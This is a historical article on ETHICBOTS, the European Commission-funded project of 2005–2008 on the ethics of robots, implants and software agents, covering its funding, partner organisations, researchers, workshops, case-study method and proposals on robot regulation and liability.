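# ETHICBOTS: the European project on the ethics of robots, bionics and AI, 2005–2008

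## How the project was founded and funded, 2004–2005

ETHICBOTS was a European Union project on the ethics of living with robots, joining electronic devices to the human body, and relying on software that acts on its own. The name stands for "Emerging Technoethics of Human Interaction with Communication, Bionic and Robotic Systems". The project used "techno-ethics" to mean the ethical study of technologies that interact with human beings or become part of them. Guglielmo Tamburrini, a philosopher of science at the University of Naples Federico II, coordinated the work, and nine partner organisations from five countries took part. The project's contract number with the European Commission, SAS 6 – 017759, appears in the full title of *Techno-Ethical Case-Studies in Robotics, Bionics, and Related AI Agent Technologies* by Weber, Capurro and colleagues (2008), one of the reports the project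 had to submit to the Commission.

The contract began on 1 November 2005 and was to run for 24 months, until the end of October 2007, but a six-month extension moved the end to 30 April 2008. *ETHICBOTS*, the project record of Fraunhofer, a German research organisation that was one of the partners, gives the start date and the later end date. Because of the extension, the literature disagrees about how long the project lasted. Gill and Tamburrini's *Guest editorial*, an introduction to an issue of the journal *AI & Society*, gives the originally planned two years. *Ethical Regulations on Robotics in Europe* (Nagenborg, Capurro and colleagues, 2008), a paper from the same volume of the journal, dates the project 2005–2008. The dates "2005–2007" also reflect the original plan.

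### Robot ethics before the project

When ETHICBOTS began, robot ethics had existed as an organised subject for less than two years, though its vocabulary was slightly older. Veruggio (2005), in *The Birth of Roboethics*, traced the word "technoethics" to the collaboration between José María Galván, a theologian at the Pontifical University of the Holy Cross in Rome, and Paolo Dario, a roboticist at the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna in Pisa. Galván used the word in 2001 at a workshop on humanoid robots at Waseda University in Tokyo, and later published an article on it in a robotics society's magazine.

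Gianmarco Veruggio, a roboticist at the Scuola di Robotica (School of Robotics) in Genoa, coined the narrower term "roboethics". Veruggio used it to mean the ethics of the people who design, make and use robots, and left aside the question of whether a robot could have morals of its own. IRI's *Roboethics*, a timeline by a robotics institute in Barcelona, dates the coinage to 2002, while *EURON Roboethics Roadmap* (Veruggio, 2006) places the first official use in 2004. Both dates can be right if Veruggio coined the word some time before using it in public.

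The First International Symposium on Roboethics took place at Villa Nobel in Sanremo on 30 and 31 January 2004. According to the closing report, Scuola di Robotica's *Primo Simposio Internazionale di Roboetica* (2004), the school organised it with Dario's laboratory at Sant'Anna and Galván's institute of theology, and announced it at a press conference in the Italian Senate. Philosophers, lawyers, sociologists and anthropologists met roboticists there. One of the anthropologists, Daniela Cerqui, grouped the participants' attitudes into three kinds. Some participants regarded their work as purely technical and saw no social or moral responsibility in it. Others cared about near-term questions, such as whether a robot that helps elderly people follows social conventions. The rest considered the longer-term problem of the gap between rich and poor countries, and wondered whether robotics should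 develop differently to be more useful to the poor ones.

Veruggio argued for starting early by comparing robotics with nuclear physics and genetic engineering. Scientists in those fields had faced the ethical consequences of their work only under the pressure of "dramatic and troubling events", and by then a shocked public in many countries wanted to halt the applications or control them tightly. Roboticists could still discuss ethics before a similar event occurred in their field. The argument was partly ethical and partly about protecting robotics from a backlash, and both motives reappear in the ETHICBOTS proposal.

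Also in 2004, the robotics society of the IEEE, the international association of electrical and electronics engineers, set up a technical committee on roboethics. Its members were Dario, Kazuo Tanie and the roboticist Ron Arkin. IRI quotes the committee's remit, which included the unintended use of robotics research in war and preserving "human integrity" when people interact with robotic and bionic systems.

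On 18 April 2005 this committee held a workshop in Barcelona, during the IEEE's main robotics conference. Veruggio opened with the history of roboethics. Tamburrini and Roberto Cordeschi spoke on roboethics and scientific method, Arkin on robots in warfare, and Takanori Shibata on artificial emotional creatures. Dario discussed the ethics of research on hybrid bionic systems, which combine living tissue with machine parts. Atsuo Takanishi compared how people in Japan and Europe perceive robots. Galván spoke last, on joining natural and artificial "hardware".

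Three of these speakers came from institutions that would hold the ETHICBOTS contract: Tamburrini from Naples, Dario from Sant'Anna and Veruggio from the Scuola di Robotica. Galván's university did not join. The project began before the Barcelona meeting, though much of its later subject matter was on the programme there. Proposals had to reach Brussels by October 2004, so the application was already six months old when the speakers met. Sanremo, by contrast, took place three months before the Commission first published the call.

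### The funding line

The European Union funds research through framework programmes that last several years. The sixth, FP6, covered 2002 to 2006, though projects it financed could run on after 2006. FP6 included a specific programme called "Structuring the European Research Area". Within that programme was an activity called "Science and society", which was meant to bring researchers, policy-makers and the public into closer contact. The official description, *Science and society* on CORDIS (the European Commission's public database of research projects), divides the activity into three strands and puts ethics in the one on responsible research. That strand aimed to keep fast-moving science in harmony with Europe's ethical principles and varied cultures through dialogue, networking, training, monitoring and "early warning".

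As Veruggio reminded the Barcelona audience, all research under FP6 also had to comply with fundamental ethical principles, including those in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights of 2000. Applicants had to describe the ethical issues that their projects raised, and the Commission put sensitive proposals through an ethical review. This procedure screened individual projects, while the "Science and society" money paid for the study of ethical questions across whole fields of technology.

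Each year the Commission turned the general aims into topics that researchers could apply for. Topic 2.1.2 in the 2004 work programme was "Ethics: emerging issues, and the international dimension". CORDIS's *Call for proposals* announced it as part of a wider call for research into ethics. The CORDIS entry for ETHICBOTS lists the same topic number and the name of the call, FP6-2004-SCIENCE-AND-SOCIETY-9.

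The European Commission's *Zaproszenie do składania wniosków* (2004), the Polish version of the call in the Union's Official Journal, sets out the terms. The Commission first published the call on 30 April 2004. Ten countries joined the Union the next day, and on 30 June the Commission republished the call in all the official languages, including the new ones, with a new deadline of 15 October. The Commission set aside about 5.4 million euros, with 0.4 million for networking and dialogue and 5.0 million for the "emerging issues" topic. A proposal under that topic needed at least three independent organisations from three different countries. ETHICBOTS had ten, from Italy, Germany, France, the United Kingdom and Switzerland.

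Evaluators assessed the proposals in a single stage and knew who the applicants were. The Commission expected results within four months of the deadline and the first contracts within eight, by the middle of June 2005. ETHICBOTS started four and a half months after that. The delay may not be significant, because the eight months applied only to the first contracts under the call.

Applicants under the topic could choose between two kinds of grant. A "specific targeted research project" paid for research designed to gain new knowledge, or for a demonstration that a new technology worked. A "coordination action" paid for bringing together people and existing work, and could cover conferences, meetings, studies, staff exchanges, information systems and expert groups. ETHICBOTS was a coordination action, so its members could survey the robots, implants and software that other laboratories had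 built, debate them in workshops and write joint reports, but they could not use the grant to build a robot or run their own laboratory programme.

The amount the EU paid is unknown. CORDIS gives "no data" for the EU contribution and total cost of the coordinator and each of the nine partners, and no total has turned up in other public records. The topic's budget of 5.0 million euros is only a rough ceiling, since CORDIS's *Commission re-publishes research into ethics call for proposals* described the budget of the whole call as indicative. The 5.0 million euros was for all the successful proposals under the topic, so the EU probably paid ETHICBOTS far less.

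### What the proposal promised

Tamburrini was a philosopher of science, not a roboticist. A biography from ISODARCO, an Italian organisation that runs courses on disarmament and conflict, lists a doctorate from Columbia University in 1987 and a chair in the philosophy of science and technology at Naples. It describes Tamburrini's main interest as the methodology of robotics, AI and the cognitive neurosciences, meaning how researchers in these fields form and test their claims. The Barcelona talk on scientific method came out of the same interest. Studying methodology is useful preparation for techno-ethics, because judging whether a machine is safe enough, or who should answer for what it does, depends on what anyone can reliably predict about its behaviour.

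The official objectives, as CORDIS preserves them, start from the "integration" of human beings and artificial entities, and distinguish three kinds:

- integration with softbots, which are software agents that act with some autonomy but have no physical body;
- integration with robots that share people's surroundings without entering their bodies;
- physical, invasive integration through bionics, meaning devices such as implants that connect the body or the nervous system to a machine.

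These correspond to the "communication", "robotic" and "bionic" systems in the project's name. The classification is based on how close the machine comes to the person, which allowed the proposal to cover a web agent and a neural implant under one heading. The project would have to find out whether the two raise the same ethical questions.

The objectives then list six groups of issues. The first two are the preservation of human identity and integrity, and the precautionary principle, the rule that people should guard against a serious threat of harm even before science has fully established the cause. The other four are economic and social discrimination, the autonomy and accountability of artificial systems, responsibility for uses in war (including uses the researchers never intended), and the effects of the intellectual and emotional bonds that people form with machines. The IEEE committee's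 remit also included human integrity and unintended military use, and Dario's membership of that committee is a likely link.

The applicants promised four things. They would build a community of researchers across Europe who were alert to techno-ethical questions, through workshops and training. They would help researchers explain themselves to journalists, policy-makers and worried citizens. They would set up a knowledge base on techno-ethical issues, for their own use and for outsiders. They would also supply EU and national institutions with material for "monitoring, warning, and opinion generation", a phrase that follows the funder's own description of its ethics programme quite closely. According to *ETHICBOTS* (Tamburrini, 2005), a summary in the Naples university repository, the project would first survey emerging technologies, then choose case studies from the survey, and then analyse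 the ethics of each case.

The objectives end by stating that the project wanted to shift attention in each of its activities "from limitation to encouragement, guidance, and promotion" of responsible research. Veruggio's 2006 roadmap quotes Tamburrini as saying, similarly, that "precaution should not produce paralysis of science and technology". The position is defensible, and a project that hoped to win over working engineers could hardly have opened with a list of prohibitions. But a group that sets out to encourage research may find it awkward to conclude that some line of research should stop, and the objectives do not cover that case.

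### Whether it was the first

Two later biographies of Tamburrini describe the project as a first. ISODARCO's calls it the first European Commission project on the ethics of robotics, and TU Wien's *Guglielmo Tamburrini*, a speaker's page, calls it the first European project on the subject. The two texts are so similar that they probably share a source, so they hardly count as separate evidence.

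The EURON Roboethics Atelier is the obvious other candidate for the first such project. EURON, the European Robotics Research Network, was itself part of FP6, and "research ateliers" were among the activities it funded. It had agreed to fund this one by April 2005, when Veruggio reported the grant in the Barcelona paper, more than six months before ETHICBOTS started. The Atelier was then planned for Rome in October 2005, which would have put it a few weeks ahead of ETHICBOTS. It eventually met in Genoa from 27 February to 3 March 2006, after ETHICBOTS had held its kick-off meeting in Naples on 26 November 2005. The ETHICBOTS proposal dated from 2004 at the latest.

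The Atelier received its grant before ETHICBOTS started, but met after the ETHICBOTS kick-off. The two differed more clearly in their funder and kind of work. The Atelier was almost a week of discussion, prepared by e-mail, and led to a single document, the *EURON Roboethics Roadmap*, to which more than fifty people contributed. EURON paid for it with money from the Commission. ETHICBOTS had its own contract with the Commission, involved ten organisations, was planned to last two years, and covered softbots as well as robots.

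The Atelier therefore does not contradict ISODARCO's wording, provided that "EC project" means one with its own Commission contract. The Vienna wording is too broad, because the Atelier was also European and Veruggio called it a project. The people involved do not seem to have seen ETHICBOTS and the Atelier as competitors. The Genoa programme listed ETHICBOTS as a "parallel" project. The three bodies that had proposed the Atelier (the Scuola di Robotica, Sant'Anna and a laboratory of the French national research centre CNRS) all belonged to organisations that held the ETHICBOTS contract.

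## The ten organisations and their researchers

Four of the ten organisations that held the ETHICBOTS contract were Italian, two were German, two British, one French and one Swiss. CORDIS lists them under their legal names because the Commission signs contracts with whole universities and research bodies. The project's own list names the departments and laboratories that did the work.

CORDIS lists the Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft at its Munich headquarters, but the institute that took part was in Sankt Augustin, near Bonn. The CORDIS entry for CNRS gives a Toulouse address but doesn't name the laboratory, LAAS, which works on robotics and automatic control. The Swiss partner appears as the "Istituto di Teologia di Lugano", but the unit in the project was an Institute of Applied Philosophy. A curriculum vitae at Politecnico di Milano lists a 2004–2005 research post at that institute, within Lugano's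 Faculty of Theology.

CORDIS lists the coordinator's address as the Monte Sant'Angelo campus in Naples, where the university has its physics department. The web and e-mail addresses that Gill and Tamburrini give for the project belong to the Naples branch of Italy's National Institute for Nuclear Physics. The project was therefore apparently based among physicists, although a philosopher led it.

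| Organisation | City and country | Unit or field | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Naples Federico II (coordinator) | Naples, Italy | Physical sciences; computer and systems engineering | Guglielmo Tamburrini; probably Edoardo Datteri, Francesco Donnarumma and Matteo Santoro |
| Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft | Sankt Augustin, Germany | Institute for Autonomous Intelligent Systems | Thomas Christaller, Michael Mock |
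| Scuola di Robotica | Genoa, Italy | Whole organisation | Gianmarco Veruggio, Fiorella Operto |
| Faculty of Theology of Lugano | Lugano, Switzerland | Institute of Applied Philosophy | Probably Luca Botturi and Alessandro Giordani |
| University of Reading | Reading, United Kingdom | Cybernetics | Kevin Warwick, Mark Gasson |
| Hochschule der Medien (Stuttgart Media University) | Stuttgart, Germany | Information ethics | Rafael Capurro |
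| CNRS | Toulouse, France | LAAS | Not known |
| Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna | Pisa, Italy | Biorobotics | Cecilia Laschi, Pericle Salvini |
| University of Pisa | Pisa, Italy | Philosophy | Probably Federica Lucivero |
| Middlesex University | London, United Kingdom | Interaction design | Satinder Gill |

"Probably" marks people whose field or other publications suggest they belonged to a partner, but for whom no listing confirms it. Three more researchers, Jutta Weber, Michael Nagenborg and Christoph Pingel, worked on the project but held posts elsewhere.

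### Robot builders and bionics laboratories

Fraunhofer, LAAS and Sant'Anna all built robots, so the philosophers could question people who knew what the machines could do. The grant did not pay for any of the robot building.

Christaller, who directed the Fraunhofer institute, was the first author of a 2001 German book on robots and society. The project's ethicists took their definition of a robot from it. Nagenborg and colleagues define robots as complex machines with sensors and motors "that extend the human capability to act". If a robot extends what a person can do, the person is still the one acting, so it is harder for a manufacturer or user to blame the machine.

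Laschi was a roboticist at Sant'Anna, where Dario's group designed robots modelled on living things, and devices to connect to the human body, so the group belonged to both the robotic and the bionic parts of the project. Salvini, a colleague, worked on the social and ethical side of the same research.

Warwick, the professor of cybernetics at Reading, was the consortium's best-known member outside academia. In 2002 surgeons had placed an array of a hundred electrodes in a nerve in his left arm, and he used the signals to operate a robotic hand. Gasson worked on the same experiments. RoboLaw's *Other members of consortium*, a page from a later European project on robotics and law, describes the Reading staff as interested in using implants to increase people's mental capabilities, for example with extra senses, new forms of communication and better memory. It also mentions their part in ETHICBOTS,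 but wrongly calls the project a "NOE" (a network of excellence, a different type of FP6 grant) and says that its subject was robots that can think and act for themselves, which leaves out the implants that were Reading's speciality.

Warwick had more first-hand experience than any philosopher in the group. But he had also argued publicly for upgrading healthy people with technology, so he had a stake in the answer to one of the project's main questions.

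### Philosophers and information ethicists

Rafael Capurro, a philosopher from Uruguay who taught in Stuttgart, was probably the strongest counterweight to Warwick. He had helped to establish information ethics, the study of moral questions about computing, data and communication. He also sat on the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the Commission. A few months before ETHICBOTS began, he and another member prepared the group's March 2005 opinion on electronic implants in the human body. In it, the group was wary of implants without a medical purpose and wanted strict limits on enhancement.

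*Ethics and Robotics* (Capurro, 2007), which drew on discussions at several ETHICBOTS meetings, asks whether implants may be used to enhance people's abilities as well as restore them. One worry is that only an elite could afford the enhancement. Capurro writes that, in the worst case, unemployed people might have to accept implants to qualify for certain jobs. Making implants cheap would solve the problem of access, but it could increase the pressure on job-seekers.

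The paper also shows how an ethicist could help the engineers beyond judging their machines. Capurro complains of "sloppy" language in AI and robotics, where researchers say that a program learns, decides or has emotions and so suggest that it has intentions. Words such as "autonomy" change meaning between robotics and philosophy. Capurro also asks who develops robots, for whom, and what follows from leaving the design of new devices to computer scientists and engineers alone. The paper sees no present need to decide whether robots are persons, and recommends asking which human beings are responsible rather than debating robots' agency in the abstract. Engineers could use that advice whatever they thought of the passages on Plato and the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan.

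Capurro gave the paper in May 2007 at a workshop organised by the University of Pisa's philosophy department, another of the partners. Most of the other philosophers came from Pisa, Lugano and Tamburrini's group in Naples, and their approach differed from Capurro's. Tamburrini came to ethics from the philosophy of science, as did Edoardo Datteri, a younger researcher who studied how scientists use robots to test theories about animals and humans. Datteri had published on robot perception with Tamburrini, Laschi and Dario in 2003, so he connected the Naples philosophers with the Pisa robot builders before the project existed. Philosophers of this kind start the ethical discussion from what anyone can know about a machine's behaviour, while Capurro starts from what people want from machines.

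### The three researchers from outside

In his acknowledgements, Capurro thanks Tamburrini, Nagenborg, Weber and Pingel for discussions "within the framework" of ETHICBOTS. He lists Nagenborg at the University of Karlsruhe, Weber at the University of Duisburg-Essen and Pingel at the Centre for Art and Media in Karlsruhe. Nagenborg and colleagues give the same affiliations in their journal article on the regulation of robots. None of these three institutions held the ETHICBOTS contract.

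Naples probably hired Jutta Weber for the project while Weber taught in Germany. *Jutta Weber*, a profile from Thealit, a women's cultural organisation in Bremen, lists Weber as a contract researcher on ETHICBOTS from 2005 to 2008, with Tamburrini as the principal investigator. The entry ends with "University of Freiburg", which had no part in the project, because a layout error has moved each university's name to the end of the entry above its own. The error is clear in the first entry, which places Weber's professorship since 2011 at a university in Vienna, although the top of the same page says Paderborn. Moving the names back attaches Naples to the ETHICBOTS contract and Duisburg-Essen to a visiting professorship in 2006–2007. An older profile, also called *Jutta Weber*, confirms the professorship at Duisburg-Essen.

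Weber had trained as a philosopher and worked in science and technology studies, a field that examines how scientists and engineers work and how society shapes what they make. Weber's 2003 book compared ideas of nature in philosophy, science studies and artificial intelligence. Capurro's paper cites Weber's feminist critique of caring robots, and the paper's questions about whose culture robots reflect are close to Weber's interests.

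Nagenborg was a philosopher whose Karlsruhe doctorate was on privacy and information technology. According to *Michael Nagenborg*, a staff profile from 4TU, a federation of Dutch technical universities, he belonged to a research centre on the ethics of security at the University of Tübingen from 2007 to 2013. The Karlsruhe affiliation therefore covers only the first part of the project. Nagenborg's and Pingel's connections to ETHICBOTS are less clear than Weber's. Both wrote with Capurro on the subject that the project paid Stuttgart's ethicists to study, so they probably worked with the Stuttgart team, but no contract or staff list confirms this.

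### Interaction design and public outreach

Satinder Gill of Middlesex University studied how people understand each other through gesture, rhythm and unspoken knowledge, and what happens to that understanding when they communicate through a computer. Gill could therefore work on the bonds between people and machines, one of the main issues in the project's proposal. Gill also did much of the project's academic publicity. Gill and Tamburrini wrote a conference report, *Workshop of the ETHICBOTS project* (2007), for a German journal of technology assessment, and the guest editorial in *AI & Society*.

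The Scuola di Robotica promoted robotics to schools and the public, and was neither a university nor a research laboratory. Its work made it a natural partner for a project that had promised to help scientists talk to journalists and worried citizens. Its founder, Gianmarco Veruggio, had built underwater robots for Italy's National Research Council before turning to ethics. Veruggio and Operto (2010), in *Ethical and societal guidelines for Robotics*, recall that when Veruggio named the Sanremo symposium, the word "roboethics" was in no encyclopedia and could not be found on Google.

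Veruggio continued to promote the subject under that name during ETHICBOTS. In April 2007 he and Fiorella Operto, a colleague at the school, presented *The Roboethics Roadmap* at a workshop in Rome during the IEEE's robotics conference. That year's European conference on computing and philosophy added a track on robot ethics chaired by Veruggio, according to its announcement on Mediamatic. These were not ETHICBOTS events, but they reached many of the same people. They may partly explain why later writers remember "roboethics" better than "techno-ethics".

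### Who was missing

According to CORDIS, the proposal was for the project to include researchers from seven disciplines: artificial intelligence, robotics, anthropology, moral philosophy, philosophy of science, psychology and cognitive science. The partner list covers AI, robotics and philosophy well. It includes no department of anthropology or psychology, although Gill's work overlapped with psychology and individual members may have had training in either subject.

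None of the ten partners was a company, so the robot builders all came from public or non-profit research. The partners also included no hospital and no organisation of patients, disabled people or workers, although the project planned to examine surgical robots and implants. Members of these groups could attend workshops, but they had no part in running the project or drafting its deliverables for the Commission. All ten partners were from western Europe, and none was from the countries that had joined the Union in 2004.

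Perhaps the most surprising absence is a law faculty, because the project intended to advise on policy. The article on regulation had four authors, who worked in philosophy, information ethics and science studies, and at a media-arts centre. They read many directives and treaties, and their article is useful as a survey. A lawyer might have been better able to say which rules a court would apply to a robot.

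### Who wrote the case studies

The fifth deliverable, D5, is the best guide to who did what, because it examined particular technologies: implants, brain-computer interfaces (systems that turn brain activity into commands), surgical robots, a cleaning robot, combat aircraft and educational software. The fourteen people it credits are Botturi, Capurro, Datteri, Donnarumma, Gasson, Gill, Giordani, Laschi, Lucivero, Salvini, Santoro, Tamburrini, Warwick and Weber.

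The authors' other work suggests how they divided the subjects. Warwick and Gasson almost certainly covered the implants, since they had carried out the experiments. Lucivero and Tamburrini published an article on the ethics of brain-machine interfaces in 2008, so they are the most likely authors on that topic. Datteri and Tamburrini are the best candidates for surgery robots. The table of contents in Capurro (2009), *Ethics and Robotics*, the introduction to a book that Capurro edited with Nagenborg, lists their chapter on robots in health care. The same book has a chapter by Weber on robotic warfare and human rights, so Weber probably covered the combat aircraft. Botturi, a specialist in educational technology, is a good match for the educational software. It is less clear who covered the cleaning robot. Sant'Anna was developing street-cleaning robots at the time, which points to Laschi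 and Salvini, but Fraunhofer's engineers also knew mobile robots well.

If this is roughly right, Warwick and Gasson would have written about a technology they were promoting, and Weber about one Weber criticised, so the project did not leave the technology to engineers and the ethics to philosophers.

Paderborn University, where Weber later became a professor, has a catalogue record of D5 whose author list differs from the one in the document. The record credits Weber and colleagues, ten people in all. Seven are also on the document's list. The record adds Christaller, Mock and Nagenborg, and leaves out Botturi, Donnarumma, Gasson, Gill, Lucivero, Santoro and Warwick. Anyone who cites D5 from this record therefore omits both Reading researchers from a report on implants.

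The catalogue lists Weber first among the ten names and the rest in alphabetical order. For the article by Nagenborg and colleagues, it also moves Weber from third place to first, without reordering the others. It seems to list its own professor first, so Weber's position is no evidence that Weber led the work on D5.

That does not explain why the names themselves differ. But the catalogue lists the same ten people for the project's sixth deliverable (D6), *Ethically Motivated Recommendations for EU Policies and Regulations concerning Robotics* (2008). Perhaps the ten wrote D6, and whoever entered the two reports copied their names to D5. The fourteen names in the D5 document itself are more reliable. Neither list includes Veruggio, Operto or any known member of LAAS, so the Genoa school and the French laboratory must have contributed mainly in other ways, such as through the meetings.

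## Workshops, method and first publications, 2006–2007

The project held its first workshop on 17 and 18 October 2006 in Naples, almost a year after the project began. The workshop was called "Ethics of Human Interaction with Robotic, Bionic, and AI Systems: Concepts and Policies". The subtitle fits the project's two audiences, since the philosophers and engineers wanted clearer concepts and the European Commission was paying for advice on policy.

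Alan Mackworth, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, gave an invited talk, *Can We Know The Robot Will Do The Right Thing?* (2006). The title combines the problem of predicting what a robot will do with that of deciding what it should do. Engineers can sometimes prove that a robot's program meets its specification, which helps with prediction, but somebody has to decide what the right thing is before an engineer can specify it. Tamburrini's group in Naples worked mostly on prediction, and Capurro and the information ethicists mostly on what robots should do.

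The organisers put an extended abstract of every presentation on the project's website and printed a book of abstracts, which Gill and Tamburrini later offered to readers of *AI & Society*. This book may be *International Workshop on Ethics of Human Interaction with Robotic, Bionic, and AI* (2006), which was published in Naples the same year with ETHICBOTS as its author. The website later closed, so the fullest accounts of the workshop are the printed abstracts and the four-page report that Gill and Tamburrini published in April 2007.

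Capurro discussed the ideas in his paper on ethics and robotics at several other consortium meetings, but he gives no dates for them. He presented the paper at a workshop held in Pisa on 17 and 18 May 2007, titled "L'uomo e la macchina. Passato e presente (Pisa 1967–2007)" ("Man and machine, past and present"). This was probably not a project event, since Capurro describes it as the philosophy department's workshop and mentions the ETHICBOTS meetings separately.

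### How the project chose and examined its cases

The project had promised to begin with a survey of emerging technologies, and the first deliverable, D1, was part of that work. A survey covering robots, implants and software agents was bound to find more devices than ten organisations could study closely, so the second deliverable, D2, set out how to select devices and how to examine them.

D2 sorted the cases by three criteria: imminence (how soon people would encounter a technology), novelty (whether it raised questions that older machines had not) and social pervasiveness (how much of society it would reach). Industrial robots were already widespread by 2006 but no longer new, while a robot with a legitimate claim to civil rights would be very new, but nobody expected one soon. The criteria favoured technologies between these extremes, which suited a project that had to advise governments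 within two years. None of the criteria measures how bad the harm could be. A remote but disastrous possibility would score low on imminence, so the consortium would have needed another reason to study it.

The project then examined each chosen case in two ways. "Applied ethics" started from the individual rights listed in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. "Socio-ethics" meant looking for the assumptions about people and society that designers build into a technology, often without noticing. Satinder Gill also used the word "socio-ethics" in the title of an article for *AI & Society*.

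Several of the project's researchers wrote about robots that help nurse elderly people, an example that does well on all three criteria. Laboratories were already developing these robots, they would take over work that had always involved human contact, and most families have an elderly member who may one day need care.

Applied ethics would begin with the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. Article 25 recognises the right of elderly people to a life of dignity, Article 26 covers the integration of people with disabilities, and Article 7 protects private and family life. Nagenborg and colleagues point out that for some old or ill people, contact with nurses is one of the last chances to talk to anybody. They suggest replacing a nurse with a machine might therefore need special justification. They also ask whether companies, and perhaps the state, should have a duty to help users maintain the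 machines. A robot working in someone's bedroom also raises a question of privacy.

A socio-ethical analysis would examine the designers' assumptions. In the Pisa paper, Capurro asks what idea of social behaviour engineers translate into software when they build a sociable robot, and who fits the standards that such robots embody. For a nursing robot, the question is what the designers think care consists of. If they treat it as a series of tasks, such as lifting, washing and handing out pills, a machine can take over the tasks one by one and nothing seems to be missing. The robot might comply with every right in the Charter and still be based on a poor idea of care. An analysis of rights alone could easily miss this, because no individual patient's rights have been violated.

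*Caregiving robots and ethical reflection* (Decker 2008) judged the same machines differently, starting from the philosopher Immanuel Kant's formula of humanity, which forbids treating a person merely as a means to someone else's ends. Michael Decker did not belong to the consortium, though he had written the 2001 German book on robotics and society with Thomas Christaller of Fraunhofer. Kant's formula limits the replacement of nurses to save money, but it leaves open how much human contact a patient is owed.

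### Two journal issues

Two journals published most of the academic work related to the project in this period. The first was the *International Review of Information Ethics*, whose December 2006 issue was on robots. Jutta Weber edited the issue with Karsten Weber and Daniela Cerqui, the anthropologist who had classified the participants' attitudes at Sanremo. Veruggio and Operto wrote the opening article, on roboethics, and Tamburrini and Dante Marino wrote one on responsibility for robots that learn, though the issue was not an official project publication.

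*The Quest for Roboethics* (Capurro, 2011), a later survey of the field, reprints the abstracts. Jutta Weber contributed a dialogue with Dirk Söffker, based on their e-mails, about whether an autonomous robot that communicates and makes decisions like a human is still a machine. Peter Asaro distinguished three meanings of "ethics in robotics": the ethical systems built into robots, the ethics of the people who design and use them, and the ethics of how people treat them. He wanted researchers to address all three together, whereas ETHICBOTS concentrated on the second.

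John Sullins went further and argued that a robot could be a moral agent without being a person if it met three conditions. The robot must be significantly autonomous from its programmers and operators. People must be unable to explain its behaviour without ascribing to it some intention to do good or harm. It must also behave in a way that shows an understanding of its responsibility to others. In Sullins's view, a robot that met all three would have moral rights as well as responsibilities. The ETHICBOTS ethicists thought the question could wait. Their position was easier to defend in 2006 because no robot then came close to meeting the third condition.

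The second journal was *AI & Society*, whose volume 22, issue 3, contained eleven articles and the guest editorial by Gill and Tamburrini. The articles appeared online between July and October 2007, and the printed issue is dated 2008. The editorial refers readers to the Naples abstracts, so the issue probably grew out of the workshop, although this does not show which authors spoke there.

Five of the eleven articles came from people who worked on the project or at its partner institutions:

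- Gill on the socio-ethics of interactive technologies;
- Matteo Santoro, Marino and Tamburrini on learning robots;
- Nagenborg, Capurro, Weber and Pingel on regulation;
- Pericle Salvini, Edoardo Datteri and Paolo Dario on hybrid bionic systems;
- Federica Lucivero and Tamburrini on brain-machine interfaces.

The other six were by outsiders. Larry Stapleton wrote one on ethical decisions in a large information-systems project and co-wrote another on privacy with Peter Carew and Gabriel Byrne. Abbe Mowshowitz wrote on technology as an excuse for questionable ethics, and Richard Rosenberg wrote on the social impact of intelligent machines. Decker's article on care robots and one by René von Schomberg completed the issue.

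Von Schomberg, one of the authors, worked for the European Commission, which funded the project, in the research directorate that dealt with science and society. He had circulated an earlier version of his argument as a Commission working document in January 2007. *From the ethics of technology towards an ethics of knowledge policy* (von Schomberg, 2007) starts from the assumption, which he calls controversial, that existing ethical theories cannot deal adequately with scientific and technological change. Those theories focus on whether an individual can justify an intentional action, but technology also has unintended consequences.

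People usually handle this by making each person responsible for a role, such as engineer, manager or inspector. Von Schomberg thinks this has shortcomings too, and that robotics is a useful place to examine them because robots may be seen as replacements for "roles". He proposes that society assess new knowledge through organised public deliberation instead of relying on each individual's sense of duty.

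This conflicts with the article on regulation in the same issue, which insists on finding the people responsible for a robot. Public deliberation could help a government decide whether to allow a type of robot, but it is less useful to somebody who has been injured by one and needs to know whom to sue.

### The rules that already applied to robots

The project's deliverable D4 covered existing regulations. The article by Nagenborg and colleagues covers the same subject and came out of the project's research, so it is probably the best published guide to that part of the work. Its main finding is that very few ethical regulations mentioned robots, but a great many could apply to them.

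The authors limit themselves to the present and the near future. They mention David Levy's prediction that society will need a new branch of "robotic law" once almost every household has a robot, but reply that this is still far off. They therefore assume that robots and software agents are not persons and have no rights. They do not rule out a special legal status for robots, or even artificial persons one day. But the Charter puts human dignity first, and they expect considerable resistance in Europe to any attempt to treat robots as "artificial humans".

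The Charter was a somewhat uncertain foundation in 2007 because it did not become legally binding until December 2009. The authors acknowledge that lawyers found it very hard to decide how far it bound member states and private parties. They note that more than seventy research institutions in eighteen countries had signed a code for researchers that committed them to respect the Charter.

Ordinary safety law gave them a firmer basis. A 1985 directive (a European law that member states must write into national law) made producers liable for defective products, and one from 2001 covered general product safety. A new machinery directive in 2006, which member states had to implement by the end of 2009, required manufacturers to design machines that people could use without danger and to allow for reasonably foreseeable misuse. Manufacturers also had to supply instructions in the country's official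 language and take into account the general education of non-professional users.

Nagenborg and colleagues also concluded from the machinery directive that if the law can require engineers to build protection against injury into a machine, it could also require them to build in protection for other fundamental rights, such as privacy.

They also found places where the rules fitted badly. Workplace safety had traditionally depended on keeping people away from robots, which is impossible when the two work together. The directive on medical devices was vague about machines that healthy people also use. Meeting its standards was expensive, so a company could save money by selling carers a machine developed for another purpose, whether or not it suited the patients. The machinery directive did not cover weapons. They found no common European rules on the design of military robots, only controls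 on exporting them.

### Who pays when a robot does damage

The article's most concrete proposal is about robots that learn. A manufacturer might say that such a robot's behaviour was no longer the manufacturer's doing. The article rejects this excuse because the professional codes of engineers and computer scientists commit them to accept responsibility for what they make, and giving that up would be a serious break with how they see their professions. It may be hard to work out who is responsible in a particular case, but the article does not treat this as a reason to stop trying.

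Under their solution, if a learning robot causes damage, its keeper, the person who owns or runs it, must prove their innocence, for example by showing that they followed the manufacturer's instructions. In that case the manufacturer becomes responsible. The injured person, who probably knows least about the machine, does not have to prove that anybody was at fault.

The proposal is based on the law on dogs. In Germany, a dog's keeper can be responsible for a road accident if the keeper failed to control the dog and it distracted a driver, even if the dog never touched the car. Nagenborg and colleagues think the same could apply to robots. In their 2001 book, Christaller and others had doubted that the liability of animal keepers was a suitable model, but Nagenborg and colleagues reply that the rules on dogs had since become much more detailed. The comparison works well for the duty to supervise,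 but less well for the cause of the behaviour, because a robot's behaviour, unlike a dog's, can result from a manufacturer's design or software updates.

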